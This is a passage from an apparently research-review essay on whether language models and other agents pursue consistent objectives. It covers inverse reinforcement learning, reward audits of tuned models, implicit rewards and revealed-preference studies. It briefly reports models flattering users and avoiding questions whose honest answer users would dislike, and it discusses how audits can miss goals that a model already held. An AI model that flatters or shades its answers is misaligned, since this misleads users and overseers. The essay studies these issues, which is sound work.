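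Mistakes about the amount of noise are harmless by comparison. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) found that an observer can assume the wrong $\beta$ or $\alpha$ and still recover the right ranking of policies. They classified a recovered reward only as equivalent to the true one or not, so their analysis couldn't distinguish small errors from large ones.

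All these theorems describe the worst case, and one badly behaved pair of rewards is enough to make a model fail. An algorithm that preferred small rewards would never return the reward with 180 and −200. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, if the true reward stays in the set. In their longer 2024 article, they also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors and better models reduced them. So a roughly correct model may often be good enough in practice, though nobody can guarantee it in advance.

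The theorems don't apply to a policy that didn't come from a reward. The distance compares two rewards, but for the fruit policy there is only the one that the algorithm returned. That reward can be wrong only about the policy's behaviour. The theorems also exclude any policy that the assumed model could never produce, and no reward for fruit alone can produce a policy that responds to the colour of the room.

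Even without a coherent objective, two observers who assumed discount rates of 0.9 and 0.89 could recover rewards with very different rankings from the same habits. If the system had a reward, at least one observer would be mistaken. Without one, they could only compare how well their rewards predict what the system does next.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an observer can't infer both the behavioural model and the reward from behaviour alone. They call the behavioural model a planner, and it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer has to find a planner and a reward that together produce the observed policy.

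Any reward will do, because the planner could be one that ignores its reward and always returns the observed policy. The usual remedy would be to prefer the simplest pair, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that three unhelpful pairs are always about as short as any pair that fits. For the fruit policy, they are:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that returns the fruit policy whatever the reward is;
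- a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward;
- a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does, with a planner that picks the action with the lowest.

These pairs are short because any planner and reward that fit the policy must already contain enough information to generate it, and turning a policy into one of these pairs takes only a few more lines of code. The zero-reward pair describes a habit. So preferring short descriptions doesn't distinguish a habit from a desire to do exactly what the habit does, or from a desire to do the opposite combined with planning that always picks the worst action for achieving it. The agents-and-devices test has much the same limit when its devices can be any program.

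Different pairs of planner and reward can explain the same policy, even when the observer knows that policy perfectly. For example, if we reverse the sign of any reward and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the description is about as long. An auditor who only wants forecasts can ignore this ambiguity, since both descriptions lead to the same forecasts, but it matters to someone who plans to give the system better planning abilities, because a better planner would pursue the two rewards in opposite directions.

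Armstrong and Mindermann, who were writing about people, also conjecture that the split of behavior into a reward and a planner that most of us would find reasonable takes much longer to describe than the unhelpful ones, because human biases are intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A trained network's mistakes might be simpler, which would weaken the conjecture but not the proofs.

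They conclude that observers need assumptions about planners or rewards that they can't learn from behaviour. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption. Researchers have tried learning a planner from data first and then using it to infer rewards, but Skalse and Abate report serious practical difficulties with this approach. Auditors of neural networks have an advantage over people who study humans because they can inspect the network's internals. For example, the path-building channels that researchers found in the Sokoban network gave them evidence about its planner that didn't depend on assuming a reward.

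### Rewards that switch

A more common fix keeps the behavioural model but drops the assumption of a single reward. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models an animal as switching between several distinct rewards, whereas earlier work modelled one reward that changed gradually as the animal became tired or full. In the 2023 method, the next reward depends only on the current one. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) makes it depend on everything that has happened so far.

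The PRISM method assumes that each step is Boltzmann-rational for one of $K$ rewards. A small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, estimates how likely each reward is to be the active one. The algorithm multiplies each estimate by how well that reward explains the action taken, and uses the results to assign each reward a share of the step. It then refits each reward to the steps, weighted by its share of each, updates the network, and repeats.

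In a test with known goals, a simulated agent on a five-by-five grid headed for one corner but could give up and return to the origin. Each barrier it met raised the probability of giving up by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. PRISM recovered both goals closely, and its estimates of the current goal tracked this rising probability. A single reward function would have blended the two goals.

Sheng and colleagues then applied PRISM to recordings of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 locations. Water was available at one location, at most once every 90 seconds. With three goals, the method found one reward that led to the water, one that led back to the entrance, and one that the researchers call exploration. Its average log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the best earlier method they tested. These values correspond to giving each actual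 move a probability of 52% instead of 48%.

The reward for water is convincing, because the researchers had restricted the mice's water and the fitted policy leads straight to the port. The reward for exploration is less convincing, because its policy has no clear destination and makes less confident predictions, as one would also expect of a category for leftover behaviour. The fit kept improving as the researchers added goals, but they settled on three because the maze had two obvious goals, the gains levelled off from four onwards, and an earlier study had used three.

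This kind of method can fit any policy if it has enough goals. With one goal per action, the network can give each goal the same probability that the policy gives the corresponding action. Two goals, "get apples" and "get pears", are enough to explain the fruit policy perfectly if the network can see the colour of the room, but the network has then just learned the rule "apples in red rooms, pears in green rooms".

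PRISM has a further weakness as a test of whether the goals are real. In the maze experiments, the network that estimates the current goal takes the current action as an input. If the held-out scores use those estimates, they partly measure how well the model fits a move it has already been given. With two goals, such a network could make even a policy that picked fruit at random look perfectly predictable, by assigning the goal "get apples" whenever the action took an apple. A fairer score would use only what happened before each move.

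Goal-switching is most informative when a few goals last for many steps each, so that the current goal predicts a lot of behaviour. PRISM encourages this in the maze by penalising rapid switching. The fruit policy's goals would not meet this standard if the room colours changed at random, because each goal would usually last for only a few choices.

### Checking a recovered reward

An observer can find out how much a recovered reward has missed by training an imitation model, which predicts actions directly from the situation without a reward, and testing both on behaviour that wasn't used to train either. If the imitation model predicts much better, the reward has left out some regularity in the behaviour. Sheng and colleagues compared PRISM only with other IRL methods in the maze, so their results don't show whether the mice's inferred goals predict behaviour better than an imitation model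 would.

The comparison is informative only if the reward is less flexible than the imitator, because a reward that copies the policy, such as the log-policy reward, would tie with a perfect imitator.

The choice of test data also matters. Here is the average loss per choice for five descriptions of the fruit policy, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability each description gave to the fruit the policy took. The fruit reward's weight stays at 0.85, the value learned when 70% of rooms were red.

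| Description | 70% red rooms | 20% red rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at even odds | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reward for fruit | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| Reward for fruit that suits the room | about 0 | about 0 |
| Two goals, switching with room colour | about 0 | about 0 |
| One fixed response per room colour | about 0 | about 0 |

If a researcher holds out some of the original choices at random, the fruit reward predicts them better than guessing would. If the researcher holds out a whole environment with a different mix of rooms, the fruit reward can predict choices much less accurately than guessing. But this second test can't separate the last three descriptions, because they all predict the same response to the room's colour. Separating them requires a change for which their predictions differ, such as letting the policy choose which rooms to enter.

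An observer who can't change the environment can still run a posterior predictive check, which means drawing weights from the posterior, simulating behaviour with them, and checking whether the real behaviour would be unusual among the simulations. For the fruit policy, the simulations would contain about 70% apples overall, as in the data, but this agreement is uninformative because the algorithm fitted the weights to produce it. A better statistic is the share of apples in red rooms, which would be around 70% in the simulations, give or take two or three points, but is 100% in the data. Likewise, a simulated pacing robot would switch rooms about 50 times in 100 moves, while the real one switches 100 times.

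Human behaviour also fails checks of this kind. Skalse and Abate cite work by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between data from people and data simulated with the standard behavioural models. People have goals, so a system can fail such a check and still have goals. A failure shows only that this reward and this behavioural model together don't produce the behaviour, and the cause could be a habit, a second goal, a false belief or an unusual kind of mistake.

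## What has inverse reinforcement learning recovered from language models?

Most researchers who apply IRL to language models choose the training reward themselves, so they can compare it with the recovered reward. The two usually agree fairly well. But the methods recover whatever distinguishes a tuned model's outputs from those of an earlier version, and that difference exists whether or not tuning gave the model an objective.

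### Text generation as a decision process

*rePIRL* (2026) uses IRL to train reasoning models rather than to audit them, and it treats each token as an action with its own reward.

Audits of finished models tend to use a simpler setup. In Bou and colleagues' audit of detoxified models, discussed at the start, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action that ends the episode. Because there are no later steps, the observer can't be wrong about the discount rate or the consequences of actions, but the audit also can't detect planning. A model that writes a bland reply now to achieve something later in the conversation looks the same as one that writes bland replies out of habit.

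The two main studies limit the reward to a weighted sum of a frozen language model's internal activations as it processes the response.

### Recovering a toxicity reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, began with a toy example in which a small model completed sentences of the form "The [noun] is [adjective]". In 500 attempts it produced 151 toxic adjectives, 217 non-toxic ones and 132 words on neither list. After training with a reward for non-toxic adjectives, it produced 499 non-toxic ones and no toxic ones. The researchers inferred a reward that mostly ranked non-toxic sentences above toxic ones. But the tuned model had used only 31 different non-toxic adjectives, so listing those words would describe its behaviour about as well as saying that it avoids toxicity.

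In the main experiment, the researchers tuned two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a policy-gradient method with a classifier's toxicity score as the reward. They then paired non-toxic outputs from the tuned models with toxic outputs from the original models, and looked for a reward function that scored the non-toxic outputs much higher. The loss penalized incorrectly ordered pairs more heavily than it credited correctly ordered ones. They trained only the final linear layer.

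On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards classified 84.2% correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. (A breakdown of the smaller model's errors is hard to square with this. It shows the reward catching only 50% of toxic sentences and passing 99.2% of the others, which works out at about 75% accuracy.)

When the original tuning had gone badly, with toxicity scores barely different before and after, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, which is chance. The algorithm still returned a reward, which averaged about 406 for one kind of sentence and 407 for the other. An auditor can learn from such a result that tuning made no difference the reward could capture. The result doesn't show that the model has no objective, since the untuned model might have had one that tuning didn't change.

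The high accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem because they measure how well the recovered rewards sort labelled sentences, not how well they predict what the tuned model will write. Neither recovered reward was an exact copy of the training reward, since both were slightly more accurate than the classifier that supplied it, and an exact copy would have made the same mistakes as the classifier.

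Tuning cut the larger model's rate of toxic outputs only from 23.7% to 22.2% on a standard set of prompts, yet the reward recovered from it was more accurate than the smaller model's. The training data probably explains this. The researchers drew their examples from 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic sentences, which they describe as "perfect demonstrations", so the reward could learn to recognize toxicity from the examples even if the tuned model had hardly learned to avoid it.

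Joselowitz and colleagues also edited some of the test sentences. When they paraphrased a polite paragraph about deleting articles, the classifier's score barely changed, from 5.21 to 5.28, but the recovered rewards fell from 14.3 to 6.6 and from 18.3 to 7.8. When they removed an insult from a short complaint, the classifier's score rose from 1.28 to 4.13, while the smaller model's recovered reward stayed at about 1.4. The recovered rewards evidently measured something related to the training reward but different from it.

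The fitting procedure also produced many different rewards, one from each of its 60 passes through the data. For the smaller model, the researchers picked out eight that performed about equally well. Three mainly penalized toxic text, three mainly rewarded non-toxic text, and two favoured overall precision. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. That makes sense for someone who wants a reward to train on, but it is a problem for an auditor, because the tuned model had only one training reward and its behaviour gives no reason to prefer any of the eight.

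Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since a reward for polite text and a penalty for toxic text may differ only by a constant. Other differences between rewards, such as how they rank two polite replies, would affect any model trained on them.

### The Alignment Auditor's checks

Bou and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tried to deal with this ambiguity by estimating a distribution over rewards. Every feature weight starts with a normal prior centred on zero. The data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, $o^+$ from the tuned model and $o^-$ from the untuned one. A standard model of comparisons, called Bradley–Terry, gives the probability that the tuned response "wins":

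$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha\,\theta \cdot (\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-))\right)}$$

Here $\phi$ contains the features of a response, $\theta$ contains their weights, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The researchers approximated the posterior with an independent normal distribution for each weight.

The experiments covered seven models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. The recovered toxicity reward ranked 75.2% of pairs correctly for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. In a second task, where the training reward was a model of helpfulness, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

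Their main measure of progress is how far the posterior narrows as they add data over five rounds. They report the log determinant of its covariance, which falls as the posterior narrows. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 with one round and −897 with five, while accuracy hardly changed (76.0% and 75.2%). The drop is spread over 2,048 weights, so the standard deviation of each weight fell by about 16% on average.

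More importantly, the posterior would have narrowed whatever the data looked like. In this kind of approximation, the best-fitting standard deviation $s_i$ of each weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{s_{i,\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{s_{i,\text{old}}^2} + \alpha^2 \sum_{\text{pairs}} \mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]\left(\phi_i(o^+)-\phi_i(o^-)\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability for the pair. Nothing in the sum can be negative, so new data can only make $s_i$ smaller. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half, which is when the reward gives no reason to favour either response. If someone ran the audit on two copies of the same model, the posterior would still narrow, and perhaps faster. Bou and colleagues suggest that a widening posterior would flag conflicting data, but here only an unfinished fit could widen it. As with the fruit policy, a narrow posterior is no sign that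 the model describes the system.

Another check looks at whether the audit is appropriately uncertain about unusual text. The researchers planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, then tried to identify the affected responses by the variance of their inferred reward. This worked well, with a score of 0.86 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with about 0.56 for a toxicity classifier. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a response's distance from the training data. That correlation is close to a matter of arithmetic, because the variance of a linear reward is

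$$\text{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_i s_i^2\, \phi_i(o)^2$$

The researchers had shifted every feature to average zero on the training data, so this sum is a weighted squared distance from the average training example. That distance can help an auditor spot unfamiliar text, but it would for any model.

The retraining check is more demanding, and the reward from the first round failed it. When Bou and colleagues trained a fresh model on that reward, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced coherent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original reward had.

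A model with no objective could pass all of these checks. Suppose a developer had tuned the model by imitation, training it on polite text without a reward. Its outputs would still be more polite than before, and a weighted sum of features would still separate the new outputs from the old. The posterior would narrow, its variance would rise on unfamiliar text, and a fresh model trained on the recovered reward would probably become polite. The audit can show that two models don't differ, that a text is unusual or that a reward is unsafe to use, but it can't show that a model has no objective.

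### The penalized optimum and implicit reward

A better audit of the same kind would have the same difficulty, because every tuned model is optimal for some reward. The argument starts from the way developers usually train language models on a reward. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the version before tuning. For a single prompt with possible responses $y$, the policy maximizes

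$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The second term, averaged over responses, is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\left(R(y)/\beta\right)$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the first equation leaves

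$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right)$$

The policy affects only the divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Training multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, and a smaller $\beta$ makes this factor more extreme.

Now run this backwards. Take any tuned model $\pi$, however it came about, that gives positive probability only to responses the reference model could also produce. Set

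$$R(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Then $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$ equals $\pi(y)$, so $Z$ is 1 and $\pi$ is exactly optimal. The log-policy reward is the special case in which the reference model chooses uniformly at random.

For example, fine-tuning a model to imitate a collection of emails might raise the share of its replies that end with "Cheers" from 1% to 50%. If nothing else changes and $\beta$ is 0.1, the model is optimal for a reward of about 0.39 for replies that end this way and −0.07 for all others, even though its training used no reward. Someone could also add random noise to the model's weights and calculate a reward for which the damaged model is optimal.

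This affects how to interpret direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular training method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. A developer using DPO shows the language model pairs of responses and adjusts it so that $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is higher for the response people preferred, without training a separate reward model. This quantity is called the model's implicit reward, and the original paper's subtitle is "Your language model is secretly a reward model".

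The mathematics behind that phrase is correct, but every tuned model has an implicit reward, including the one that learned to write "Cheers", so having one isn't evidence that a model is a maximizer. The implicit reward would be informative if it predicted something new, such as which answers people prefer on unfamiliar topics or how the model behaves when its choices have different consequences.

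The implicit reward also describes only what tuning changed. If a model flattered users in 90% of its replies before tuning and still does so afterwards, its implicit reward for flattery is zero. An auditor who relied on the implicit reward would miss any goal that the reference model already had.

The IRL studies are estimating this same quantity. If one response comes from the tuned model and one from the reference model, Bayes' rule gives the odds that response $a$ is the tuned one and response $b$ the other:

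$$\frac{\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi(b)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

The logarithm of these odds is the difference between the two implicit rewards, divided by $\beta$. With enough data and flexible enough features, the Bradley–Terry method would therefore converge to the implicit reward, up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use this relationship explicitly, training a network to pick out the tuned model's response from a set that also contains four responses from the reference model. They tested this on versions of Llama-2-7B that they had tuned with five known reward models. The recovered rewards ranked responses much as the known ones did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89.

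These correlations could have been low, so they test the formula in a way that a narrowing posterior does not. They show that penalized training changed the model's probabilities roughly as the formula predicts, which is good evidence that IRL can reconstruct a training reward from a model's outputs. But the comparison only measures fit, and doesn't test whether the model would pursue that reward in a new kind of situation.

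### Rewards inferred from language-model agents

Agents are a better subject because their choices have consequences beyond the text. The values that Okcu and colleagues inferred for gpt-oss-20b predicted fewer than half of its moves in the key-and-door grid. The agent might have been hard to describe as a maximizer, or the method might have been too weak to find its values. A control helps separate these explanations. In a four-room grid, the researchers fitted the same kind of value function to the same activations, but replaced the agent's moves with optimal ones. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The method can therefore recover a consistent objective when the moves reflect one, so a weak method is a less likely explanation for the agent's low score. Okcu and colleagues still caution that they recovered an inferred preference structure, not the model's "true value function".

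Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used far fewer parameters. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout medical cases and asked each model for the probability of a disease and, separately, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then fitted three penalties, for false positives, false negatives and deferrals. With penalties of 1, 5 and 0.5, for example, the best policy is to rule the disease out below a probability of 10%, diagnose it above 50%, and defer in between.

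With the basic prompt, the fitted costs and stated probabilities accounted for between 61% and 82% of each model's decisions. The models' own descriptions of their costs accounted for only 24% to 60%. Scores close to 100% were possible, and some models reached them when the prompt included a probability. However, some models deferred almost every time under the basic prompt, and any high enough cost for errors would explain that.

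Two probability thresholds describe the example policy as well as the three costs do, so the fit alone is no reason to prefer an objective over a rule. Yamin and colleagues also used the costs to predict how much the models' decisions would improve if the prompt supplied the correct probabilities. The predictions failed, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual improvement. Supplying a probability also changed the costs implied by the models' decisions, with the models acting as if deferring had a higher cost, so the costs fitted under one prompt didn't carry over to the other.

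*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports more success with transfer. The agents played three games about sharing costs and resources with a scripted partner. The researchers told the agents what to care about, using 24 profiles that combined concern for their own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The researchers then inferred these priorities together with several kinds of imperfect decision-making, including short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the last move. Models fitted in one game helped predict choices in the others, and the inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions.

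This design allows for habit, at least simple repetition, as an alternative explanation to the preferences. One of the 24 profiles gave no weight to any outcome, which comes close to a test case with no objective. The formula requires the preference weights to add up to 1, so it can express indifference only by treating the agent's choices as noise. Abels and colleagues left this profile out of the comparisons that needed a target. A useful check would be whether the method gave that agent a precision near zero or found a preference anyway. The other profiles show that IRL can recover goals given in a prompt, which is easier than recovering goals instilled by training.

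### Controls that could show there is no objective

The most useful control would be a model trained only by imitation. A researcher could collect text that follows a simple rule, such as containing no banned words, train a model to imitate it, and audit that model in the same way as one tuned on a toxicity reward. If both audits returned a confident reward for polite text, the method would be detecting a difference in outputs rather than an objective. Beigi and colleagues used imitation in their experiments as a rival way of copying a tuned model, but they did not audit a model trained only by imitation.

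Imitation reframed as IRL still needs this control. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents learning from demonstrations as ordinary imitation with the added requirement that the policy be optimal under some reward model. With the usual penalty, every tuned model is optimal for its implicit reward, so this requirement rules out no policies unless the researcher limits the reward model.

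Suppose a developer deliberately trains a model on conflicting rules, making it more polite than before on 75% of topics and ruder on the rest. A reward that depends only on the response, as in *The Alignment Auditor*, would favour politeness and put about 75% of pairs in the right order. Bou and colleagues reported almost exactly this accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B. Their model was probably just noisy, but accuracy alone can't distinguish one noisy objective from two conflicting rules. The auditor would have to check whether the errors cluster by topic.

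*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) focuses on pairs that the recovered reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally. It uses these pairs as clues to the true reward to improve the estimate. In the model with conflicting rules, the same pairs would be evidence that no reward that depends only on the response was correct.

Two easier controls would help interpret the scores. The first is to compare two sets of outputs from the same model, which should give chance accuracy and would show how much the posterior narrows when there is no real difference between the sets. The second is to test a simulated policy that maximizes a known reward, which would show how high the scores can go, as the optimal moves did for Okcu and colleagues.

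Even with these controls, an audit of ordinary responses can't distinguish a maximizer from a very good imitation of one, so the researcher would also have to test the models in a different situation. For example, each model could choose between two sets of instructions for a second chatbot, one of which leads to much more abusive replies. A model that had only learned to avoid certain words would have no reason to prefer the safer instructions, but one that was trying to reduce toxicity would. If the imitation-trained model also chose the safer instructions, that would suggest imitation can produce something like an objective without any reward.

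## Do language models behave as if they pursued one consistent objective?

Researchers have given language models thousands of choices and checked whether a single ranking of outcomes predicts all of a model's answers. Larger models' choices generally fit a single ranking better, but a ranking that predicts a model's answers to one kind of question can fail to predict its behavior in other settings.

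### Utility engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which they would prefer, requiring an answer of A or B. They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often each model chose each outcome.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

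$$\Phi(z), \quad \text{with } z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the mean for $x$ is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

Unlike the search for some reward that fits a policy, this test is easy to fail. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, but the fit uses only two numbers per outcome. If a model answered each pair arbitrarily, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately as models grew.

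Larger models also came closer to maximizing expected utility, since the value they gave a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, but a consistent ranking doesn't have to come from a goal. A model that knows the populations of American cities will rank them consistently by size without wanting cities to be large. In the same way, a model could rank outcomes consistently because it has learned what an AI assistant is supposed to prefer.

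### Sensitivity to wording and order

The most disputed result is Mazeika and colleagues' inference that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which they drew from its choices between outcomes involving different numbers of people. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gave GPT-4o a rating scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" for every pair among 11 countries. Without the midpoint, it again ranked some countries above others. The paper concludes that such preferences largely result from how researchers ask for them.

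This doesn't show that the ranking was meaningless. Developers may have trained GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal, and it could give that answer whenever it was available but still favour some countries when it wasn't. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny these preferences if asked about them directly. An indifferent agent would choose at random when forced, so a repeatable ranking needs some explanation, even if it is only a habit of breaking ties the same way. A better test would give neutrality a disadvantage, for example by having the neutral option save fewer people than either alternative.

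In the same paper, models rated job applicants' cover letters. Ratings shifted on several cultural dimensions when the researchers asked for reasons first, changed the number of points on the scale, or told the model it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested whether reversing or relabelling the options changed 30 models' choices between short-term and long-term options. The size of the order effect depended on the time horizon, and in Claude models it peaked at 20 to 50 years. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders. This keeps order from distorting the ranking, but makes a model that always picks the first option look the same as one with no preference.

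### Choices that models have to act on

Another objection to these studies is that the model's answers have no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) therefore had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Each model chose one question to answer from each of 900 pairs, and one professional task to start from each of 720 pairs.

More capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles on the questions. Some of this trend came from weaker models that favoured options in one position. Without the models that had a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for professional tasks, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they consider position bias a kind of incoherence. But a fixed bias towards the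 first option is easier to account for when recovering a reward than contradictory preferences are, because it can be included as an extra term.

Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't like. The pooled effect was 310 Elo points, meaning that, other things being equal, a model would choose the other question about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. If so, an auditor who looked only for the training reward would miss them.

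A preference that predicts a model's choices may have no influence on how hard the model works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Blind AI judges compared 8,400 matched pairs of entries, each with one entry written for an outcome the model ranked highly and one for an outcome it ranked low.

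The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The models could do better, because their entries won 76.8% of the time when they were told how important it was to perform well. They also responded somewhat to what the sponsor would fund. When the sponsor would fund something generically harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

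This is strong evidence against treating the fitted utilities as the models' objective. A maximizer would write a better essay if doing so made an outcome it preferred more likely. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but their reaction to harmful causes makes that explanation less convincing. That reaction could be a contextual heuristic, a trained response to harmful requests that doesn't depend on how the model ranks outcomes.

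Researchers can use a model's choices to recover a preference that training gave it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that trained an open model to have a known degree of risk aversion, for two different degrees, and precisely recovered both from choices on menus the model had never seen. The method uses single-token answers, so it measures the preference a model has before it reasons. Whether that preference persists after the model reasons, or carries over to other economic settings, is an open question.

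### One noisy ranking or several consistent ones

Mazeika and colleagues treated a model's contradictions as noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues that these contradictions often come from a mixture of several rankings, each consistent on its own.

A mixture of rankings can produce cyclic preferences without any noise. Suppose a model follows each of three rankings a third of the time: A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. No single ranking predicts this cycle, however noisy the choices.

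The researchers tested whether the choices of seven open models satisfied a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B and B over C, each at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The condition holds for any single ranking with equally noisy scores. In nearly all cases, the models violated it more than sampling error would explain, even when the researchers held the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

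This doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues' model, which allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. Unequal noise can break the condition even with one ranking. But it can't produce a true cycle, and Chawla and colleagues found some. When they asked which person a runaway car should sacrifice, gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

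They then fitted mixtures of up to five rankings. In most cases, a mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest on the car dilemmas and on comparing the half-lives of isotopes. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit put nearly all the weight on one ranking. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking for the car dilemmas, which favored protecting children and pregnant women, but about three for judging which of two jokes was funnier. So one model can look like a consistent maximizer in one domain and not in another.

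A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities, its main ranking put Denver 41st, while two others, with a combined 41% of the weight, put it third. The model seems to have been confused about Denver's population. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could look like a mixture of rankings, and that they have no independent evidence, for example from the models' activations, that the rankings exist inside the models.

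### The hot mess

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested consistency by looking at mistakes. They wanted to know whether future AI systems will fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal at all. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

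Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

where $i$ runs over the questions. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means that its mistakes come entirely from inconsistency.

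For example, suppose a question has two options and the model picks the right one 70% of the time. If we write the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), the model's average answer is (0.7, 0.3). The squared bias is $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$, the variance is $1 - 0.7^2 - 0.3^2 = 0.42$, and the error-incoherence is $0.42/(0.18 + 0.42) = 0.7$.

In this simple case, the score equals the model's accuracy on the question, so a model that improves from always wrong to right 70% of the time gets a higher incoherence score. The paper's main results use a version based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, where the score doesn't exactly equal accuracy, but the squared-error version gave similar patterns.

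The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software problems (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety.

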